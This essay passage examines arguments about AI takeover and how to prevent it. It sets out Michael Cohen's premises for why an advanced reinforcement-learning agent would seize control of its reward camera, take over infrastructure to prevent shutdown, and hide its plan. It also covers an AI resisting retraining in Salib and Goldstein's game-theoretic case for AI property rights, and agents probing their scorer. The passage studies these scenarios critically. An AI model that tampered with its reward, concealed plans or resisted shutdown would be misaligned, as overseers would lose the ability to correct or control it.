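Cohen explains the idea with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box always displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. We want the agent to conclude that it is rewarded for improving the world, but everything it has seen fits equally well with being rewarded for whatever number is in front of the camera. It could test this by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it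 up to the camera. If its reward goes up, it has learned that it should control the camera, and once it does, the state of the world no longer affects its reward.

Cohen defends the argument's six premises in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and says where each might fail.

1. *The agent can come up with explanations of its surroundings at least as well as a person can.* Critics who, like Turner, doubt that trained systems aim at reward would say that it needn't think about the source of its reward at all. Cohen replies that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what earns reward in each, and would probably try the same approach elsewhere. The critics point out that people learn from dopamine without living for it. He answers that people also have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, which reinforcement didn't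 give them.
2. *It understands what it could gain by learning more, and acts on this rationally.* An agent designed to be pessimistic about anything unfamiliar might never run the test. Neither might one whose training keeps it close to human behaviour, which is a common technique.
3. *It has no strong built-in bias against the camera explanation.* An agent that has only ever seen chessboards might well have one, since a world that consists of chess is simpler than a world with computers in it. But Cohen expects the most useful agents to work in the real world and to have a model of it.
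4. *The test is cheap.* For an agent that looks ten hours ahead, an hour's experiment takes up a tenth of the time it cares about. For one that looks ten years ahead, it takes about a thousandth of 1%. An agent that stops learning after its training can't benefit from the experiment at all.
5. *If nobody can show in theory that taking control of the reward is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.* Cohen himself has proposed a design meant to avoid this, in which the agent and its human operator are sealed in a room until the episode ends.
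6. *A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one if it is possible to win.* This is nearly true by definition, and Cohen makes no claim about AI that is merely as clever as Einstein.

If all six hold, the agent will want to keep control of its reward for as long as possible. People might interfere and machines might fail, so it can always use more energy for further precautions. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for things like growing food.

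Such an agent needs human infrastructure at first, since its reward arrives through a computer that people built and supply with power. But this need leads it to seize the infrastructure. Cohen says an AI could kill everyone only if people couldn't shut it off, and that preventing a shutdown would require taking over strategically important infrastructure. So he and AI Impacts agree that the AI would have to secure the infrastructure before killing anyone. They differ mainly on whether people would notice. Cohen assumes a capable agent would choose a plan that nobody would detect until it was too late.

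The first, third and fourth premises seem to me the most doubtful for systems like today's. Companies usually stop training a language model before they release it, and much of its behaviour comes from imitating people. But companies also want agents that pursue long projects and learn on the job, which would make the fourth premise more plausible. If METR is right, the agents in the Hugging Face incident were already trying to find out how their scorer worked, though that is far less than taking control.

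Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at at least 39% if AI reaches human level by 2070, using figures he calls deliberately optimistic. But these are his personal estimates, including a 90% chance that the EU would ban dangerous agents and a 50% chance that Saudi Arabia would. The podcast's host also points out that the paper tells one specific story about how AI could go wrong. An error in that story wouldn't show that AI is safe or that the dependence argument is right.

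### Giving AI something to lose

The best argument that AI systems would preserve human institutions is that they might need human law themselves. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. The proposal covers systems that can plan strategically, have some real power and have different goals from people.

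Under present law an AI is its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to switch off or retrain the first. The AI then has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike before it can. Salib and Goldstein think that this traps both sides in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off with peace. In each cell of this table, with figures made up for illustration, the first number is what people get and the second is what the AI gets:

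| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| People attack | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Threatening the AI with punishment won't help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. Promising not to switch it off won't help much either, because the AI can't count on people to keep the promise as it grows more capable. A contract never to destroy each other would also be worthless, because the side that was destroyed couldn't enforce it.

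But courts can enforce small contracts. People could, for example, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer drug, and make another deal the next month. Suppose the expected gains from trade raise each side's payoff from peace by 5, to 11, while a surprise attack brings only 8. Neither side then wants to attack if it is sure that the other won't. Each still does better by attacking if it expects an attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Keeping the peace is the better choice if the other side is more than 40% likely to do the same. If trade adds 20, that threshold falls to 10%.

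Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may be why countries whose economies depend on each other are less likely to go to war. But trade doesn't guarantee peace. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war in 1914.

### What if people have nothing to sell?

An AI with property and contracts has a reason to keep the peace only while it gains more from trading with people than from taking what they have. Trade could become worth very little once machines do most jobs better than people, while land and energy would still be worth taking. Planning for the long run doesn't necessarily make trade the better choice, because an AI could use land it took for as long as it could trade.

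Salib and Goldstein reply that trade could remain worthwhile for much longer than many people expect. Humans may stay better at some valuable tasks. Even if they don't, they may have a *comparative advantage*, meaning they give up less than the AI does by doing a particular job. Suppose an AI can earn $100 an hour designing drugs or inspect ten buildings in that hour, while a person can inspect only one. Each inspection the AI does costs it $10 in lost drug design, so it gains by paying a person less than $10 to do it instead.

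That works only as long as the AI's time is scarce. If another copy costs 2 an hour to run and can inspect ten buildings in that time, nobody will pay a person more than 0.2 per building. Comparative advantage means there is some wage at which hiring the person makes sense, but the person may not be able to live on it. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, although horses could surely still do some useful work. In Cotra's third stage, supremacy, people's work no longer covers the cost of dealing with them and feeding them.

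Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that very capable robots could have reason to respect people's property even if people had nothing to sell. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares a future with such robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer and needn't share the locals' values, but wants them to respect property. Hanson argues that people could have a long and prosperous future if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people. He makes a similar case about computer emulations of human brains in *The Age of Em* (2016). Robots that robbed humans would give every other property owner reason to fear being next, which would put at risk a system they all relied on.

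Hanson's argument is the most promising form of the dependence argument, because the AI systems would depend on law itself. But they would need law only for dealing with each other. A legal system can protect some owners reliably and leave others out, much as McGuire's government could serve its own people and exploit an internal colony. The lawyer Ernst Fraenkel, who practised in Berlin until 1938, described such a system in *The Dual State* (1941). Nazi Germany needed predictable courts to keep its economy running, and the courts went on enforcing contracts between most businesses while the regime stripped Jews of legal protection. German firms did not conclude that their own property was at risk, and many bought Jewish businesses for far less than they were worth.

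So human property would be safest if AI systems found it hard to separate from their own. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) suggest tying the two together through "algorithmic corporations", which AI systems would run and people would own. Each corporation would hold the money, energy and, above all, computing power that its AI systems need whatever their goals. If the corporation harmed someone, a court could make it pay damages. The AI systems would then lose resources they needed, so they would have a reason to avoid causing harm even if they were indifferent to the law.

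This would make AI systems bear more of the damage they cause, but only up to the value of the corporation. A corporation with $1 million in assets can lose at most $1 million, even if it does $1 billion of damage. The losses of an American thrift's owners are limited in the same way. Lawmakers could require insurance or more capital, although banks found ways around a similar rule. Courts would also have to be able to collect. Salib and Goldstein say that rights for AI are no panacea and that catastrophic conflict could still break out in many ways. To the worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power, they reply that wherever the rights make any difference, they make peace more attractive. But an AI that had become rich enough to influence the courts could keep the property rights it needed and weaken everyone else's.
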